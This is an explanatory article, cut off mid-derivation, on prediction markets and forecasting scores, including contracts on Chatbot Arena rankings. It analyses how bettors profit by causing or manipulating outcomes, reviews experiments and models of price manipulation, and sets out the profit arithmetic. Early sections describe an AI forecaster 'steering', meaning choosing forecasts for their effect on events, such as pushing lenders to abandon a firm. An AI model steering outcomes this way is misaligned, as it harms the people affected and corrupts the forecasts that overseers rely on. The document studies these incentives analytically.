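# When forecasts about AI reward people or AI systems for making them come true

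## How can a forecast give someone a reason to cause what it predicts?

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum, usually $1, if a stated event happens. In 2026 Polymarket, one of the two largest such markets, offered a contract on which company would have the best AI model at the end of June. The winner would be the company whose model ranked first at noon Eastern time on 30 June on the public leaderboard of Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. By May, trading in the contract had reached about $5 million, according to Polymarket Explorer's *Which company has best AI model end of June?*.

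Suppose a trader spends $400 on 1,000 of these contracts, at 40 cents each, betting that one company will lead the table when it is checked. The contracts pay $1,000 if the company leads and nothing if it doesn't, so the trader gains $600 if the forecast is right. The trader can also do a little to make it right, because members of the public can vote on Chatbot Arena. Someone who made the same forecast but held no contracts would have no particular reason to vote for that company's models unless those models gave better answers.

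Any reward for accuracy, financial or not, can become a reward for interference if the forecaster has some influence over the event. For example, developers can train an AI system to forecast, or grade it on the accuracy of its forecasts, and the system then scores better when events turn out as it predicted.

### Contracts, prices and settlement

The law firm Steptoe explains that traders on a prediction market take positions against one another rather than a bookmaker. Apart from fees, one side's winnings equal the other side's losses. A trader who thinks the event will not happen can buy a "no" contract, which costs about 60 cents when a "yes" contract costs 40.

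People commonly read the price as a probability. Pew Research Center's *Trading volume on prediction markets has soared in recent months* gives the example of a "yes" price of 40 cents, which stands for a 40% chance. A trader who believes the true chance is 55% expects the contract to return 55 cents on average, so that trader buys at 40 cents. Others who agree also buy, and the price rises until it no longer looks cheap to them. Traders who think the chance is 25% push the price down. The price ends up as roughly an average of traders' opinions, weighted by how much money each will risk.

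Reading the price as a probability is only approximate, because fees and the habits of small traders distort it. Chernikova (2026), in *Institutional trading on Kalshi jumped 4,124% in six months*, reports the view of Eric Zitzewitz, an economist at Dartmouth College, that one group of institutions trades against small traders' biases, such as overpaying for long shots. The reading also depends on traders not influencing the event. If a trader can change the ranking, a price of 40 cents has to include the chance that this trader will try.

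Settlement, which Polymarket calls "resolution", is the decision, by a named source and rule, whether the contract pays. The details matter to anyone who wants to interfere. Under the terms of *TOPMODEL*, a contract from Kalshi, the other large platform, a named model wins if it ranks first on Chatbot Arena at 10:00 a.m. Eastern time on a set date. Ties go to the model with the higher Arena score, then the one with more votes, then the one released earlier. Later corrections to the leaderboard do not count, so if Chatbot Arena's operators removed a batch of bogus votes a week later, the payout would not change unless Kalshi had already opened a review of the outcome. A companion contract, Kalshi's *TOPAI*, covers companies and has a daily check, so a company wins if it is alone in first place on any one morning before the deadline.

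A contract's settlement can also differ from the fact that people thought they were betting on. Kalshi and Polymarket both had contracts on whether the rapper Cardi B would perform at the Super Bowl halftime show in February 2026. She danced to the music, but nobody could tell whether she was singing. Kalshi found the case ambiguous and settled at the last price before it paused trading, 26 cents for "yes" and 74 cents for "no", as Fortune (2026) reported. Polymarket's contract first settled as a "yes", which drew a dispute. The AI contracts have a similar gap built in, because first place on the Arena text leaderboard does not mean the best model for every task, as the comparison site DeFi Rate warns.

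### Grading a forecast without a bet

A forecaster can also work for a score. Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, ran a question on whose model would lead the Arena text ranking on 13 November 2026, and at one point its crowd gave Google 41%. To grade such forecasts one needs a formula that compares a stated probability with what happened. The best-known is the Brier loss: the squared gap between the stated probability and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. Take a forecast of 70%:

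- if the event happens, the loss is (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09;
- if it does not, the loss is (0 − 0.7)² = 0.49.

The attraction of this formula is that exaggeration does not pay. Someone who really believes the chance is 70%, and reports 70%, expects a loss of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Reporting 90% to look bold raises the expected loss to 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25. Retreating to a cautious 50% gives 0.25 as well. In general, if the true chance is *p* and the forecaster reports *q*, the expected loss is

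*p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)².

The term on the right is the penalty for reporting something other than the true chance, and it is zero only when *q* equals *p*. A formula that makes honest reporting best in this way is called a proper scoring rule. Honest reporting is guaranteed to be best only if the forecast does not affect the event.

The condition matters because of the other term, *p*(1 − *p*), which reflects how uncertain the event itself is. It is 0.21 when the chance is 70%, a little under 0.05 when the chance is 95%, and zero when the outcome is certain. A forecaster cannot reduce this term by reporting honestly, only by influencing the event to make it more predictable. The forecaster can then report the new probability honestly.

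The trader with 1,000 contracts wants one company to win, but a scored forecaster gains from either outcome, provided it becomes predictable. The Brier loss is just as low for a correct forecast that something will certainly not happen as for a correct forecast that it certainly will.

### Four routes from forecast to event

*Outcome manipulation* is acting to change the event one has bet on. For example, an executive at an AI company who holds contracts on the company's own model might bring its release forward from July to June so that it tops the table in time for the bet to pay. The model really would be better than its rivals. Customers might be pleased, or the company might have cut its testing short, but the bet gives the executive the same reason to act in both cases. Such interference need not make the market look wrong. If the price rose while the executive was buying, it rose towards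 what then happened, and researchers who later studied the market's accuracy would count it as a success.

In *settlement manipulation*, the bettor changes the measurement that decides the bet, whether or not the underlying fact changes. The trader who votes for a company's models regardless of their answers is a clear example, because the votes don't improve the models. The contract is literally about the ranking, so the voter has also changed the event people bet on, and in such contracts outcome and settlement are hard to tell apart. A workable test is whether the thing the ranking is supposed to measure has changed.

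In *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, Dai, Jia and Yu (2026) studied a Polymarket contract that paid $1 if Bitcoin's price was higher at the end of a five-minute window than at the start. They found a burst of Bitcoin trading in the last ten seconds, whose size and timing fit traders pushing the price past its starting level to win their contracts. They inferred this motive from trading patterns and profits.

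A trader may also engage in *price manipulation*, which is trading to move the displayed probability in order to influence other traders or something outside the market. A company's backer might push its price from 40 to 60 cents so that journalists and investors see it as a favourite, and treat any loss on the contracts as the cost of publicity. This changes the event only if some of those people act on what they see, for instance by giving the company money that it then spends on a better model. Most of the older research on manipulation concerns this route, and its findings are fairly reassuring. In the studies that Dai and colleagues review, other traders discounted the manipulators' orders, or the price soon went back. Those findings concern whether a false price can last, so they have little bearing on a trader who causes the predicted event.

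*Steering* means choosing a forecast for its effect on the event instead of for its accuracy. It requires no bet and no action beyond the forecast. Suppose lenders rely on an AI system's forecasts of which firms will fail. If the system gives a shaky firm a 95% chance of failure, the lenders may withdraw, and the firm may then fail for lack of credit. A forecast is performative if publishing it changes the probability of what it predicts. Many honest forecasts are performative, but they are not steering because the forecaster didn't choose them for that effect.

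People often confuse insider trading with these four. It means betting on confidential knowledge of an event, without necessarily causing it. An employee who knows that a strong model will come out on Tuesday and buys contracts on Monday takes money from less informed traders, but the release would have happened anyway. The executive who moves the release date and also bets on it is both trading on inside knowledge and causing the outcome.

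Rules against insider trading do not automatically cover manipulation. The terms of a Kalshi contract on AI rankings, as they appear in Solflare's *Which companies will have a top-ranked AI model this year?*, bar employees of the ranking body and anyone who holds material non-public information. An outsider who plans to cast a few hundred votes belongs to neither group, unless the plan itself counts as inside information. Price data can partly distinguish the two, because a price move caused by manipulation should fade, unlike one that reflects real news. Dai and colleagues found that Bitcoin's late price moves partly reversed within ten seconds.

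In the sociologist Robert Merton's classic 1948 example of a self-fulfilling prophecy, depositors hear a rumour that a sound bank is about to fail, rush to withdraw their money, and so cause the failure. The chain of cause and effect is the same as with the shaky firm and its lenders, but nobody in Merton's story was rewarded for the rumour's accuracy or chose it for its effect. Removing a forecaster's reward may therefore stop steering, but it will not stop a prophecy that nobody was rewarded for making.

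### Where the worry came from

The fear that a bet could pay someone to cause the event it predicts is older than Polymarket and Kalshi, and it was first about murder. In 1994 Timothy May, a member of the "cypherpunk" movement, which wanted to use cryptography to put private dealings out of the state's reach, wrote of "assassination markets". Jim Bell developed the idea in his 1995–96 essay *Assassination Politics*. People would add money anonymously to a pool attached to a named person, and the pool would go to whoever correctly predicted the date of that person's death. The killer is best placed to predict the date, and because the money is formally a prize for the prediction, criminal liability is harder to assign.

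An anonymous developer opened a website along these lines in 2013, with bounties on Barack Obama, the central banker Ben Bernanke and a former Swedish justice minister, Beatrice Ask. All three were still alive in November 2026. The prizes were evidently not enough, though one site with a handful of targets does not show that the scheme could never work.

The idea had already ended a government project. From 2001 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, funded work on a Policy Analysis Market, in which traders would buy and sell contracts on political developments in the Middle East. The San Diego firm Net Exchange developed it, and work by Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, helped inspire the design. On 28 July 2003 two senators, Ron Wyden and Byron Dorgan, told reporters that the market would allow trading in assassinations, coups and terrorist attacks. Wyden called it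 "a federal betting parlor on atrocities and terrorism". The Pentagon announced within a day that it was cancelling the project.

Hanson rejected the description of the project as an assassination and terrorism market. In a 2007 account, he traced the senators' examples to faint background images on the project's website. A section covering less than 2% of two sample screens mentioned an assassination of Yasser Arafat, a North Korean missile attack and the overthrow of the king of Jordan as colourful examples of possible miscellaneous items. In a study of the press coverage, he also argued that the better-informed reports had favoured the project.

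This is a persuasive answer to the charge about what DARPA was building, but it doesn't resolve the more general worry that a plotter could profit from a large contract on a coup if one existed. That worry never depended on the sample screens. The Defense Department argued that markets gather dispersed and even hidden information, which implies that a plotter's bet would also give a warning. Whether the incentive or the warning is stronger depends on how much the plotter could win and how closely anyone was watching the price. The Policy Analysis Market, designed for about 10,000 users, closed before it could provide any evidence.

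### How much money is at stake

Prediction markets are now far larger than any the senators were considering. Pew Research Center found that combined monthly volume on Kalshi and Polymarket rose from less than $5 billion in September 2025 to about $24 billion in April 2026. The Block's *Kalshi and Polymarket's combined volume reaches all-time high in July* (2026) reports $50.6 billion for July, including Polymarket's separate US platform. Basis Desk's *Prediction Markets Hit Record $123.6B October Volume* (2026), which relays figures from the venture firm a16z's crypto arm, reports $123.6 billion for prediction markets as a whole in October.

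These totals overstate the money involved. Pew's method counts each contract at its $1 face value, whatever the buyer paid. The October total also uses face value, but traders paid $22.7 billion for those contracts, or about 18 cents per dollar of face value. Open positions totaled $3.1 billion.

Most of the trading is on sport. Sports contracts and "combos", which bundle several bets into one, made up about 85% of Kalshi's volume in the 30 days before 20 November 2026, according to data Chernikova cites. *What We Learned About Prediction Markets From Robinhood's Q3 Earnings* (Gouker, 2026) reports that about $68 billion of Kalshi's roughly $142 billion in third-quarter volume was in parlays, bets that pay only if every part comes true.

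AI contracts attract far less money than contracts on major sports events. Kalshi's market on the 2026 World Cup final drew about $1.9 billion, some 380 times the $5 million that Polymarket's June contract on the best AI model had attracted by May. The size of the particular contract limits what a manipulator can win, because the winnings have to come from other people who traded it. Kalshi's terms for its contract on AI companies also set a position accountability level of 25,000 contracts per member, a threshold at which the exchange can start asking a trader questions. A trader who reached that level at 40 cents a contract would have paid $10,000 and could make a profit of $15,000.

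## When is changing the outcome worth more than it costs?

Someone who holds *N* contracts paying $1 each, and who can raise the chance of the event by *d* at a cost of *c*, gains on average by acting whenever

*N* × *d* > *c*.

For the trader with 1,000 contracts on one company's model, a burst of voting that would raise the company's chance of leading the table from 40% to 50% is worth $100, because *d* is 0.1. The voting is worthwhile if the time, money and risk involved amount to less than $100. The $400 that the trader spent on the contracts doesn't affect this calculation, because that money is gone either way. The trader would have the same reason to vote if the contracts had cost 90 cents each.

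The purchase price matters to someone who is still deciding whether to buy. They can subtract the price from the chance of the event after acting, then multiply by the number of contracts. The plan is profitable on average if the result exceeds the cost of acting.

*Manipulation, Informed Trading, and Regulation in Leveraged Event-Linked Markets* (Nechepurenko, 2026) divides the cost of changing an outcome into three parts: the action itself, the expected penalty for getting caught, and the expense of trading, which includes moving the price against oneself. Borrowing can make a marginal plan profitable, because a bribe may cost the same however large the bet. Suppose a trader has $1,000 and can raise the chance of an event by 10 percentage points at a total cost of $300. The plan is profitable only if the trader holds contracts with a face value above $3,000, three times the trader's own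 money. This reasoning fails if the risk of detection or the expense of trading rises steeply with the size of the position. An enforced position limit also caps the gain, however much the trader borrows.

A person's stake outside the market also matters. Robin Hanson, in a chapter of Hahn and Tetlock's *Information Markets* (2006), imagines a company market on whether a project will meet its deadline, and an employee who would gain $200 worth of professional reputation if it does. The employee pays $50 for a contract that pays $100 if the project is late. A delay would bring in $100 but forfeit $200 of reputation, so the employee still prefers to finish on time. With three such contracts, the employee would prefer the delay. Colleagues with no other stake in the project would have a reason to delay it after even a small bet against it. By the same reasoning, an AI company's employee with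 valuable shares might need a very large bet to want a launch to fail, but a contractor without shares would not.

The bettor and the person who acts can be different people. The blog post *Prediction Markets are for Outcomes Beyond Our Control* considers a market on whether its author, Lsusr, will publish something the next day. A trader could buy contracts that pay out if Lsusr publishes, then offer Lsusr a small fee to do so, even if Lsusr had never heard of the market. Hanson doubts that this works well for serious sabotage, because people with money and people with access have to find one another, and each approach risks exposure. That is a good reason to expect few hired saboteurs, but it applies much less when the person who can act only needs to open a trading account to profit directly.

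### How market depth limits the position

The condition takes *N* as given, but someone has to sell the contracts, and large purchases push up the price. This effect is easiest to calculate when a program sets the price by formula. *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (Rasooly and Rozzi, 2025) describes such a program, called an automated market maker, on Manifold, a website where users create markets and trade in a platform currency called mana. The program holds *y* yes-shares, which pay 1 if the event happens, and *n* no-shares, which pay 1 if it doesn't. It sets the price of a yes-share at *n*/(*n* + *y*), so the price rises as its stock of yes-shares falls.

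Suppose a trader spends *x* on yes-shares. The program first turns the money into *x* yes-shares and *x* no-shares, which it can do because one of each is always worth exactly 1. It adds these to its stock. It then gives the trader enough yes-shares to bring the product of its two holdings back to *yn*, where it started. The trader receives

*x*(*n* + *x* + *y*)/(*n* + *x*)

yes-shares. If the trader can make the event certain, every share pays 1, and subtracting the *x* spent leaves a profit of

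*xy*/(*n* + *x*).

The fraction *x*/(*n* + *x*) is always less than 1, so the profit never exceeds *y*, however much the trader spends. The profit comes out of the *y* yes-shares that the program held at the start.

The table shows one market at three points in time. The product *yn* is 190,000 at each point, and profits are shown before subtracting the cost of causing the event.

| Price of yes | Yes-shares held (*y*) | No-shares held (*n*) | Profit from spending 100 | Most that anyone can earn |
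|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,900 | 100 | 950 | 1,900 |
| 50% | 436 | 436 | 81 | 436 |
| 95% | 100 | 1,900 | 5 | 100 |

Long shots therefore give the largest reward for causing the event. The sums on Manifold are tiny. When Rasooly and Rozzi ran an experiment there, 1,900 mana converted into a $19 donation to charity. But the pattern also holds on Polymarket, where traders post their own offers to buy and sell. Someone who finds 10,000 contracts on offer at 5 cents, and can make the event certain, stands to gain $9,500, compared with $500 if the contracts were priced at 95 cents.

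Long shots also pay better when the trader has only partial control. Suppose two people trade in the market above, and each can add 45 percentage points to the chance of the event. One can raise it from 5% to 50%, the other from 50% to 95%. Each expects the most profit from buying until the price matches the raised chance, which takes 1,800 shares in both cases, so *N* × *d* is 810 for both. The first trader pays about 336 for the shares and expects a profit of 564, while the second pays about 1,464 and expects 246.

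When a contract trades at 95%, betting against the event is also a long shot. A saboteur could earn at most *n*, again 1,900, by preventing it. Preventing an event may also be easier than causing it, since one engineer can often delay a software release that takes a whole team to finish.

Lsusr proposes that if someone would change the outcome for $500, the market works when its liquidity (how much one can bet without moving the price very much) is below $500 and breaks when it is above. The table suggests that this rule is too simple, because a market can become unsafe as its price changes, even with the same person and the same formula. If each share paid $1, Lsusr could earn far more than $500 by publishing when the price was 5%, or by not publishing when it was 95%. The most Lsusr could earn would be below $500 in both directions only when the price was between about 43% and 57%.

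Many long shots are unlikely because they are hard to bring about, so *c* is large too. The worrying cases are events that are unlikely only because nobody has had a reason to make them happen, such as a post by a blogger who seldom writes.

### Selling out instead of acting

A plan to cause an event can also fail because other traders expect it to succeed. A commenter on Lsusr's post gives the example of a contract that costs $1 and pays $100 if a post appears. The writer buys one, intending to publish the post. Other traders work out the plan, perhaps from the price movement, and bid the contract up to $99. The writer could now publish and make $99, or sell immediately and make $98 with no work or risk. The writer would obviously sell, and would then have no financial reason to publish.

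The commenter concludes that such markets reward people for making unlikely events look possible, but only weakly reward them for making those events happen. This seems right for a small trader who can sell easily. A trader with a large position may drive the price back down by selling, and is more likely to be left holding contracts that pay only if the event happens.

The motive also remains after the contract is sold. A buyer who paid $99 will lose all of it if no post appears, and so has a reason to pay the writer to publish. Meanwhile, the writer could bet $1 that the post won't appear, do nothing, and make another $99. Traders who foresaw this would not have paid $99.

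### When traders push in opposite directions

In the cases so far, only one person could affect the event, but inside a company many of the traders may be able to. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2007), in *Outcome Manipulation in Corporate Prediction Markets*, model employees who bet on whether a project will finish on time and who can each put effort into helping or hindering it. The employees start with different opinions and also have private information. In the model, each employee works toward the outcome they bet on, so some of their efforts cancel out and are wasted.

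The traders' opposing incentives don't usually cancel completely. Suppose two traders are equally risk-averse: an optimist who puts the chance of success at 50%, and a pessimist who puts it at 10%. The model gives a price of 25%. Each trader's incentive to push is proportional to the gap between their estimate and the price, which is 25 points for the optimist and 15 for the pessimist. The optimist pushes harder, so on balance the market makes success more likely. With two equally risk-averse traders, the net push is towards success when the price is below 50% and towards failure when it is above. This is because the same effort shifts a probability near 50% further than one near 0% or 100%, so the trader whose estimate is closer to 50% has more to gain from pushing.

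Like the market-maker arithmetic, this result implies that bets tend to make an event less predictable when one outcome is much more likely than the other. It also means that opening a market to find out whether a project is on schedule may change the schedule.

Ottaviani and Sørensen find that the price can still serve as a probability that already includes everybody's efforts to change the outcome. But they prove this only for traders whose appetite for risk does not depend on their wealth, and they expect some bias otherwise. They also assume that traders ignore their own effect on the price, which they concede may be unrealistic. Their model does not estimate how much manipulation a real company should expect.

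### A game in which the traders decide the outcome

Chakraborty and Das, in *Trading On A Rigged Game*, drop that last assumption and study two players, Alice and Bob, who trade one after the other and then settle the outcome between them. One of their examples is a product release. Each player privately learns whether they can finish their share of the work on time, and later decides whether to do it. The game runs as follows:

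1. Alice and Bob each receive a private signal, 0 or 1.
2. Alice trades first, moving the price from 0.5 to whatever level she likes.
3. Bob may or may not get a chance to trade. Alice knows only the probability. If he does trade, he can move the price again.
4. Both vote 0 or 1 at the same time, and the contract pays the average of the two votes: 0, 0.5 or 1.

Bob votes honestly, according to his signal, if he hasn't traded, but a player who has already traded votes to make a profit. In one version of the game, each trader is paid the amount by which their trade reduced the price's Brier loss.

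Once Alice has raised the price, she will vote 1, because a higher result always pays her more. Bob can work this out, so he knows the result will be 1 if he votes 1 and 0.5 if he votes 0. He can set the price to match and collect the whole remaining loss. If Alice has moved the price to 0.7, Bob earns (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 by voting 1 and (0.7 − 0.5)² = 0.04 by voting 0, so he votes 1. If she has moved it to 0.85, he earns 0.0225 by voting 1 and 0.1225 by voting 0, so he votes 0. The two votes earn him the same at 0.75, so under the Brier version Alice can raise the price that far before Bob prefers to vote 0. If she bets downwards, the limit is 0.25. Other scoring formulas give slightly different limits, such as 0.8 and 0.2 for a common logarithmic one.

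The first type of equilibrium is collusive. Alice moves the price to 0.75 and votes 1. If Bob trades, he moves it to 1 and also votes 1, even if his signal was 0. Together they take 0.25 from the market's operator, and Alice gets three quarters of it. They can coordinate through the price without speaking to each other. Outsiders learn from Alice's trade only which signal she thought Bob was more likely to have.

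In the other type, Alice makes a real forecast. She sets the price at the average vote she expects, and outsiders can often work out her private signal from it.

Whether Alice does better by forecasting honestly or by following the collusive plan depends on how likely Bob is to trade. Suppose Alice thinks there is a 75% chance that Bob's signal is 1. Under the Brier version, she forecasts honestly only if Bob is at least 95.4% likely to stay out of the market, so even a 5% chance that he trades makes the collusive plan pay better. The threshold varies with the scoring formula and with Alice's beliefs. In one example with the logarithmic formula, Bob's chance of trading must reach about 17% before collusion pays better. The price stays informative when someone who helps decide the outcome is likely to have no bet on it.

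*On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly* (Chakraborty and Das, 2014), an earlier version of the work, uses a game between two people with equal control over an event to understand the worst case. It sets aside large elections, where one voter hardly matters. Adding honest voters who do not trade weakens the collusion. There are still two types of equilibrium, but when Bob is likely to trade, his choice now depends on his own signal and so reveals it. The game probably fits a small team with a release date better than it fits a public leaderboard with thousands of voters, unless a few of those voters control many votes.

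### Do other traders see it coming?

Defenders of prediction markets can reply that traders would notice if people often caused long shots to happen. Long shots would then win more often than their prices implied, and anyone could profit by buying them until the prices were right. Prices would therefore stay calibrated, meaning that events priced at 30% would happen about 30% of the time.

Traders who anticipate manipulation reduce the reward for it but do not eliminate it. If traders in the market with *yn* = 190,000 expect interference and raise the price from 20% to 30% in advance, the most a manipulator can earn falls from about 872 to 666. Someone who already holds contracts still has as much reason to act as before.

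Some evidence supports the reply. Rasooly and Rozzi report that Manifold's prices are well calibrated overall, with events priced near 40% happening about 40% of the time. But most of those events were probably beyond any trader's control. *Crowds Believe in You* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) provides a more direct test. It compares 6,150 Manifold markets in which users asked about their own futures, such as whether they would finish a draft by Friday, with 6,272 markets on outside events. Users who asked about themselves could usually influence the outcome, could trade on it, and normally decided how the market settled.

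The personal markets were less well calibrated. Their final prices averaged 49.4%, but only 45.0% of the events happened, a gap of 4.4 points, compared with 0.9 for outside events. Among personal markets with a final price between 20% and 80%, the gap was 9.4 points.

Manipulation is unlikely to be the main cause of the pricing error. If people had bet on their own success and then worked to win, there would have been more successes than the prices implied, but there were fewer. People betting on their own failure could explain the shortfall, but the prices were also too high where the person had never traded, and by a wider margin. More likely, other traders put too much faith in people's stated goals. In the personal markets, the person's own purchases were on the winning side 4 points more often than strangers' were, mostly close to the end. Chen and colleagues cannot tell whether this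 was because the person knew the outcome, controlled it or decided how the market settled. The markets also used play money, so the temptation to cheat was weak.

The average Brier loss was 0.105 for personal markets and 0.049 for outside events. Only about 0.003 of that gap came from poorer calibration. Nearly all the rest came from prices being worse at separating the goals people would meet from those they wouldn't. A market can therefore look fairly well calibrated even when it has lost much of its value as a forecast. A correction learned from earlier markets improved later forecasts by just 1.5%, which is too little to distinguish from chance.

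Prices that are well calibrated on average can also miss individual surprises. In the five-minute Bitcoin contracts, Dai and colleagues found that a side priced at 90% to 100% just before the close normally lost 1% of the time, but lost 34% of the time when a suspected push ran against it. Traders had not foreseen those pushes, but the pushes were rare, so the prices could still have been about right across all the contracts.

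The main objection would still hold even if traders had perfect foresight. Suppose that 20 out of 100 unlikely events would happen if nobody could bet on them, and that bettors cause another 10. Traders who expect this set the price at 30%, and 30 of the events happen. The price is perfectly calibrated, but 10 of the events happened only because there was a market. That may not bother anyone if the 10 events are early product releases, but an accurate price does little to make up for acts of sabotage.

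In the extreme case, one person has complete control over an event and no preference about whether it happens. That person earns more by causing the event if the price is below 50%, and by preventing it if the price is above 50%. Traders who understand this have no reason to settle on any price except 50%, where the person earns the same either way and might as well choose at random. The price is then perfectly calibrated but gives no useful information about what will happen. In Chakraborty and Das's collusive equilibrium, by contrast, the final price is exactly right whenever Bob trades, because he and Alice have already decided how they will vote.

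## How far can one trader move a price, and does the move matter outside the market?

A manipulated price can change an event only if it lasts long enough for someone outside the market to act on it. Researchers know much more about how long manipulated prices last than about how people respond to them.

### Why economists expected false prices to vanish

For a long time, most economists who studied the question thought that a false price would not last, because other traders could profit by betting against it, and their bets should soon push it back. In a 2004 review that Rasooly and Rozzi quote, Justin Wolfers and Eric Zitzewitz concluded that manipulation had little discernible effect on prices "except during a short transition phase".

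Much of the evidence came from elections. In *Manipulating Political Stock Markets*, Rhode and Strumpf (2006) looked for large trades made only to change the price, with no new information behind them. They searched the presidential betting on Wall Street between 1880 and 1944, and two later exchanges, the Iowa Electronic Market and TradeSports. They also placed 15 bets of their own in two Iowa markets on the 2000 election. They concluded that almost every attempt to manipulate the price moved it at first, but that the price soon returned close to its previous level (quoted in Deck, Lin and Porter, *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets*, 2011).

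The economist Colin Camerer found something similar at racetracks in 1998. He placed bets on randomly chosen horses, cancelled them about 12 minutes later, and saw no effect on the odds after about 20 minutes. This was a weak test of how long a false price lasts, because he had taken his money back.

Laboratory experiments let researchers control what traders know. In a 2006 experiment by Robin Hanson, Ryan Oprea and David Porter, an asset could have one of three values. The researchers told half the traders one value it did not have and told the other half the second, so together the traders had enough information to identify the true value. Some traders earned a bonus that rose with the median price. The rest could guess which way these traders would try to push the price and allowed for it, so the attempts had little effect.

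In *Can Manipulators Mislead Prediction Market Observers?*, Oprea, Porter and colleagues added observers who could watch the trading but not take part. The observers had to guess whether an asset was worth 0 or 100. Some traders earned more when more observers guessed a particular target value, which was unrelated to the asset's true value. These traders did try to move the price, but the observers' guesses were no less accurate than before.

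*A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2009) argued that manipulators can make a price more accurate. In its model, the other traders correct for the direction in which they expect a manipulator to push, so a predictable push has no effect on the price. But they cannot predict exactly what price the manipulator wants. That uncertainty makes it more profitable to know the true value, because someone who knows it can trade against the manipulator's mistakes. The higher profits can make the price more accurate on average. *Rah Price Manipulators*, a post on Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, predicts that a real-money market open to almost anyone will become more accurate as traders learn that more wealthy interests want to manipulate it.

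Deck and colleagues tested markets under conditions that deliberately favoured the manipulator. Eight traders dealt in an asset that would pay either 100 or nothing, and each had a private clue that was right two times out of three. If six of the eight clues pointed to 100, the asset had a 94% chance of paying, so a market that pooled the clues would reach a price of about 94. The manipulators knew the true answer. They earned nothing from their own trades, only from the amount that outside forecasters watching the market put on the wrong outcome.

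Under these conditions the manipulators made the price useless as a forecast and misled the people relying on it. Offers that traders had posted but nobody had accepted were still informative. Deck and colleagues ran only one session of each version of the experiment, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

Their result still exposes the older view's assumption that trading losses limit manipulation. Manipulators in the earlier experiments bore the losses from trading at bad prices, but someone who wants to mislead a government or an investor may regard those losses as a reasonable expense. Other traders can then correct the price only if they have enough money to take the other side of everything the manipulator buys.

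### Random pushes in 817 markets

The historical studies also can't show what the price would have done without the attack. To avoid this problem, Rasooly and Rozzi randomly assigned 817 markets on Manifold to three groups between December 2023 and April 2024. They bought enough yes-shares to raise the price by 5 percentage points in one group, bought enough no-shares to lower it by 5 points in another, and left the third alone. AI was the most common topic, with 103 markets, but their estimates cover all topics together.

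The trades opened a 10-point gap between the markets where they raised the price and those where they lowered it. The gap would have closed if other traders had fully corrected these changes.

| Time since the push | Gap between the two groups | Share of the push undone |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 points | 0% |
| 7 days | 7.5 points | 25% |
| 30 days | 6.9 points | 31% |
| 60 days | 5.6 points | 44% |

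A single 5-point push therefore still shifted the price by nearly 3 points on average after two months. The 60-day figure is the least precise, and the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 8 points. The figure includes 46 markets that had already settled, where an old push could hardly matter. Without them, the gap was 5.9 points.

Busier markets corrected faster. After a week, other people had undone 33% of the push in markets where the number of traders was at or above the median, compared with 17% in markets with fewer traders. The figure was 47% in markets whose questions also appeared on Metaculus, a forecasting site where users submit probabilities instead of trading, compared with 23% elsewhere. Neither difference is firmly established, because chance alone would produce differences this large about 6% of the time for the number of traders and 10% of the time for Metaculus.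 The evidence for an effect of recent trading is somewhat stronger. After a week, the gap was 4.9 points in markets with any trading in the 24 hours before the push, and 8.1 points in the others.

These markets were small, with 27 traders on average, and the pushes were cheap. Rasooly and Rozzi excluded any market in which a push would have cost more than 200 mana, then worth $2. Traders also had little to gain from correcting a push. In a market like the one with *yn* = 190,000, moving the price from 50% to 55% costs 46 mana. A trader who is certain that the true chance is still 50% can expect to earn about 2 mana by pushing it back, or 2 cents, payable to charity. Some of the false prices may have lasted because nobody thought them worth correcting.

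Rasooly and Rozzi repeated the experiment for higher stakes when Manifold briefly offered markets in a currency users could exchange for dollars, less a 5% fee. They pushed prices in 110 of these markets up or down by 4 points, at an average cost of about $16 per market. This time there was no control group of untouched markets. The gap between the markets pushed up and those pushed down fell from 8 points to 5.9 after one day and to 4.6 after six, so other traders had undone about 42% of the push by then.

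That is faster than in the main experiment, but it doesn't show that dollars made traders more vigilant. Among markets with recent trading, the correction was 43% in the dollar markets and 51% in the charity markets, so the difference in speed may have come from how active the markets were. Manifold closed the dollar markets in February 2025, before Rasooly and Rozzi could collect a full week of prices for all of them.

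### Why a small push might last

This is partly because traders have limited money and dislike risk. Someone who thinks a price is 5 points too high will bet only some of their money against it. Rasooly and Rozzi simulated a market of 11 traders whose estimates were evenly spaced from 0% to 100%. After a 5-point push, these traders reversed only about 40% of the move, compared with 82% when there were 61 traders.

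Traders also learn from the price. A person who knows little about a question may reasonably take a rise from 50% to 55% as a sign that someone else has new information. In the simulation, the more weight traders gave to the market price in forming their beliefs, the less they corrected the push. If they adopted the price completely, it never moved back. This would explain why prices corrected faster where there was also a Metaculus forecast.

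It may also explain why a small push could last when a large one would not. A rise of 5 points looks like a response to ordinary news, while a jump from 50% to 90% prompts people to check whether anything has happened. This is Rasooly and Rozzi's conjecture, which they could not test because they did not vary the size of the push within either experiment. They also suspect that their results understate the danger, because a real manipulator could buy repeatedly in the same market and vary the amounts.

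### A trader with a large share of the money

Manifold's small markets provide little direct evidence of what a very rich trader could do on Polymarket. Smart, Mark and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, studied this with an agent-based model, a computer simulation in which each trader follows fixed rules. In their main test, 100 well-informed traders bet on an election over 100 rounds. Each round, every trader receives a slightly inaccurate reading of the candidate's true standing, revises their valuation of the contract, and decides how much to buy or sell. The simulation also includes one "whale", a trader with far more money than the others, who always values the contract at 60 cents, though its true value starts at about 50.

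The whale needed about 40% of all the money in the market, or about 67 times the budget of an average trader, to cause a meaningful error. The ordinary traders made money from the whale's mistake.

A short calculation shows where such a threshold comes from. In a simplified version of the model, each trader's order is proportional to their budget and to the gap between their valuation and the price. Let *s* be the whale's share of the money, *w* its valuation, *v* the true value and *m* the market price. The price settles where buying and selling balance:

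(1 − *s*)(*v* − *m*) + *s*(*w* − *m*) = 0,

which gives

*m* − *v* = *s* × (*w* − *v*).

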